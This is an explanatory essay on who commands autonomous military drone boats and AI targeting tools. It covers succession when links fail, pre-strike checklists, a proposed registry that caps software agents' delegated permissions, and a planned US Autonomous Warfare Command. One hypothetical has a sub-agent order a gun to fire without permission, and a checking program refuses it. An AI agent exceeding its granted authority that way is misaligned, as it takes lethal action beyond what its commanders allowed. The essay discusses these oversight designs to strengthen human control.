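| Any other fire | Requires the commander's approval |
| Default if the link fails | Automatic fire may continue for ten minutes, then the boat locks its weapons and sails to a meeting point |

At 09:10 a missile hits destroyer A and the link fails. The boat is allowed to keep shooting at missiles until 09:20 because the enemy may fire more. Helicopters and lifeboats soon start searching for survivors, but they move too slowly to meet the conditions for automatic fire. At 09:20 the boat locks its weapons and turns towards the meeting point.

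The captain of destroyer B confirms acceptance at 09:26. The boat reports its position, its remaining ammunition, the objects it is tracking and any shots it has fired. The captain can now steer it, but should keep its weapons locked until the crew has located the rescuers and friendly aircraft. The captain should also issue a new permission to fire, because the morning's permission was based on a situation that no longer exists.

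If destroyer B never replies, the boat continues to the meeting point, and its remaining authority expires at 12:00. It then needs a final instruction, such as to stop and wait for collection. An enemy might capture a waiting boat, so the admiral may prefer that it permanently disable its weapons. Both options have drawbacks, and a person should choose between them before the boat sails.

Each part of the plan prevents a different failure. Without a named successor, the captain of destroyer B might be able to see the boat but have neither the authority nor the codes to control it. Without an expiry time, a boat nobody could reach might remain authorised to operate indefinitely. Without a default action, the software would choose what to do next.

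The plan also shows who is responsible for the boat. Until 09:26 the boat follows decisions that destroyer A's captain made and the admiral approved, so even its unsupervised retreat is deliberate. After that, destroyer B's captain is in command. If destroyer A's captain dies, an inquiry can still question the admiral about the plan. The force should also keep copies of the record on destroyer B and ashore so that it survives.

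Now suppose destroyer A has lost only its radio and repairs it at 09:40. Its captain may start giving the boat orders without knowing that someone else has taken over. The boat should accept orders only from the officer who most recently confirmed taking command, and destroyer A's captain should regain command only when destroyer B's captain hands it back. Having a commissioned officer in command is also one of the legal conditions for being a warship, so a gap in command could add to doubts about the boat's status.

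### Checks before a strike

Succession plans deal with losing a commander. When a commander is present but has little time, unit procedures can help. The Australian Army article about the officer with ninety seconds to approve a strike offers five drafts for units to adapt:

- **Call-and-response.** The operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and where its data came from. The commander acknowledges each item aloud before authorising the strike.
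- **Bias flag.** Staff mark a recommendation if an ally supplied the training data, nobody knows where the data came from, or engineers recently updated the model. A flagged strike can go ahead, but with more documentation and possibly a later review.
- **Second authority.** Another officer must agree if the strike passes a set threshold, such as a certain probability of civilian harm. The unit sets the longest delay this may cause.
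- **Legal officer's script.** The legal officer asks five questions, including whether the unit can identify the target as lawful without relying on the AI. The last question is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
- **After-action review.** The unit records the model, its confidence, the checks made and any flags, and sends the record up the chain so that doctrine can improve.

The legal officer in the article has thirty seconds, or six seconds for each question, which is too little time to investigate where a model's data came from. The script will work only if staff have already found most of the answers, such as which rules of engagement apply and what data the ally used. It could therefore be more useful as a checklist at the start of a shift than as a conversation during a strike.

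As with any extra approval step, the second officer should have to check a separate source, such as live video. Call-and-response could become rote, but the commander would at least learn from it which model made the recommendation.

The Cove reports no trials of these procedures and invites units to try one before their next exercise. The article also calls for Defence to publish a standard for each combination of five targeting phases, three tempos and three AI roles, or 45 in total. It suggests that lawyers might need to review decision-support software again whenever the model changes.

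Even when several human observers agree, they can be wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers. Ramos immediately acknowledged to his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

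Human approval did not prevent that mistake, but it was clear who had made the decision. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the reports. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work on the open ocean or at high altitude, but opposes them in close ground combat, where civilians and enemies mix. One officer's experience cannot establish that boundary, but it is consistent with the case for looser limits where there are few people to misidentify.

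### Stopping software from passing on authority

Officers may delegate only authority they hold. Software agents could quickly break this rule, because one agent can create others and give them tasks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry to prevent this, with a detailed plan for Australian defence.

Defence would register each AI system and the Accountable Officer responsible for it. Officers and lawyers would write the system's orders partly as rules that a computer can check. Before the system acted, a separate program would compare the action with those rules, then allow, refuse or forward it, or refer it to a person. On a drone, a dedicated chip would do this without a radio link.

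Each agent would carry a digital credential showing what it may do. An agent could create another only if its orders permitted this, and the new agent's credential could never allow more than its creator's. The paper calls this limit a "permission ceiling". Cancelling the creator's credential would also cancel the credentials of every agent below it.

Suppose a captain lets a planning agent track ships and propose targets in one area, but not fire. The planning agent creates a second agent to watch the northern half of that area. If the second agent orders a gun to fire, the checking program refuses because the agent has no permission to fire. The planning agent could not have granted that permission because it never had it to give. If the second agent asks for permission instead, the request must go to a person, since an agent may not approve requests from agents it created.

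The registry would also help with succession, because officers would record each transfer of accountability in it. The record of an engagement would show the rules in force, the program's decision, any officer who approved that decision and a digital fingerprint of the data. It should also show when the officer opened the file and approved the strike, since those times are missing for recent wars.

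The paper uses a fictional mountain rescue drone to illustrate lost contact. While out of contact, the drone checks each manoeuvre against its stored rules, and its authority lapses at preset limits, including an expiry time. If the commander cancels the mission during this period, the drone cannot receive the order until the link returns, so the expiry time limits how long the cancelled mission can continue. For example, if the commander cancels at 10:05 and the link returns at 11:00, an expiry time of 10:30 cuts the delay from 55 minutes to 25.

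The main weakness is that a validly authorized action can still rest on wrong facts. The registry would reject targeting data that someone had altered or whose origin it could not verify. But the outdated database entry for the Minab school seems to have been genuine, so the registry could have accepted it unless someone had also written a rule limiting the age of data.

Blycha and colleagues rely on several layers of checks so that one can catch what another misses. If three checks each miss 10 per cent of bad orders and fail independently, only 0.1 per cent get past all three. If all three rely on the same outdated entry, as many as 10 per cent could get through. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that shared failures weaken the protection, and that the system cannot control how carefully a person considers a request. The system's benefits are untested. The researchers plan simulations and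 have left lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

### Practice in working without the system

Crews also need to keep control when their own software fails. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick writes from the viewpoint of an executive officer, a warship's second-in-command. His first demand is that shipboard AI must work fully without an outside connection. Babick is a retired naval officer with experience of shipboard AI, so he has relevant knowledge, but he now works for EdgeRunner and may also have a commercial interest in this demand.

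He also wants the software to show which data led to a recommendation and how uncertain that recommendation is. The software must not disrupt the ship's networks, and it should measurably reduce the crew's workload. When it fails, it should fail "loudly enough that watch standers notice". The unnoticed equipment failures on the Gettysburg support this last demand.

Most of Babick's examples involve maintenance, reports, training and emergency procedures, and he worries that crews will forget how to do this work themselves. He writes that satellite navigation eroded sailors' ability to navigate by the stars within a generation, and that the Navy is still trying to restore it. Before accepting a tool, an executive officer should ask what manual process exists if it fails, whether the crew has trained to work without it, and whether the crew still has the knowledge or now relies on the software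 for it.

A ship could check this by switching the software off without warning during an exercise. Suppose a watch team correctly identifies 15 of 20 contacts by hand before the software arrives. Six months later, the team identifies 18 of 20 with the software but only 11 without it. Its normal performance has improved, but a software failure would now be more dangerous. The test would be too small to prove that the software caused the decline, but it would give the captain a reason to schedule more manual practice.

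Babick insists that an officer who accepts a machine's recommendation is entirely responsible for the outcome. This is the traditional rule for captains, but it should not excuse those who supplied faulty software or hid its limits. His demands show how much an officer depends on what the designers chose to reveal.

### Speed, radio silence and friendly forces

Tight limits and frequent contact have military disadvantages. According to a 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the radio link between drone and pilot was the most vulnerable part of the drones Ukraine was using. The article predicted that armed forces would invest in equipment to find and strike transmitters quickly, so drones would have to work for longer without radio. Babick likewise warns that transmitting can help an enemy locate and target the sender. If a drone boat sails close to a carrier, its signals could help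 an enemy find the carrier too.

Area limits can also let an enemy escape. A vessel at 30 knots crosses a 20-mile square in 40 minutes, and a drone boat confined to the square cannot follow it out. If the boat must get permission to leave, it may lose the target while it waits, even if the link works.

But an unpredictable platform also endangers its own side. If a drone boat travels at 20 knots for an hour without reporting its position, it could be anywhere within an area of about 1,260 square nautical miles. If its orders keep it inside a square 20 nautical miles on each side, friendly crews need to watch only 400. They can plan routes around that square and are less likely to mistake the boat for an enemy. An armed boat without data on where friendly aircraft are might also fire at them, as the Gettysburg did.

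This example shows that limits can partly replace contact. A boat can obey a boundary, a time limit or a list of targets without transmitting. It can also listen for a recall order without replying, although its commander then won't know whether the order arrived. The objection about radio signals is therefore a strong argument against constant live supervision but a weak one against limits the commander sets before launch. The loss of speed is real, and the commander has to weigh it against who else might be in the area.

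### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with some powers like those of an armed service. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up its own component. The new command is separate from the smaller one of the same name that US Southern Command created in April (SOUTHCOM, 2026).

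In early December the new command was still a plan, due to start work in late 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the deadline for its first operational capability. The Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, after talks with Congress about the command's powers. Vincent notes that a new command of this kind must be authorised by law, but the memo's two signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. Start-up funding is also uncertain because it depends on a budget bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*).

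The new command's approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces quickly, while "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Neither the mission statement nor the published deadlines establish who is responsible for a platform that the command supplies to another commander. Under the current Directive 3000.09, combatant commanders must use weapons in the way testers approved, so the receiving commander would probably be responsible for how a boat was used, but the new command's share of the responsibility is unclear.

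Suppose the command delivers 50 drone boats to a fleet and updates their software two months later. The update makes the boats more likely to mistake fishing vessels for attack craft, and one boat sinks a fishing vessel. The fleet commander had set careful limits based on the original test results and never learned about the change. An officer at the new command should answer for releasing the update without a warning, but investigators may struggle to identify that officer unless someone assigned the duty beforehand. A signed handover for each delivery and update could assign it by naming the officer who vouches for the software. The handover would also list the software's known faults and require the fleet commander to accept the new version before any boat uses it.
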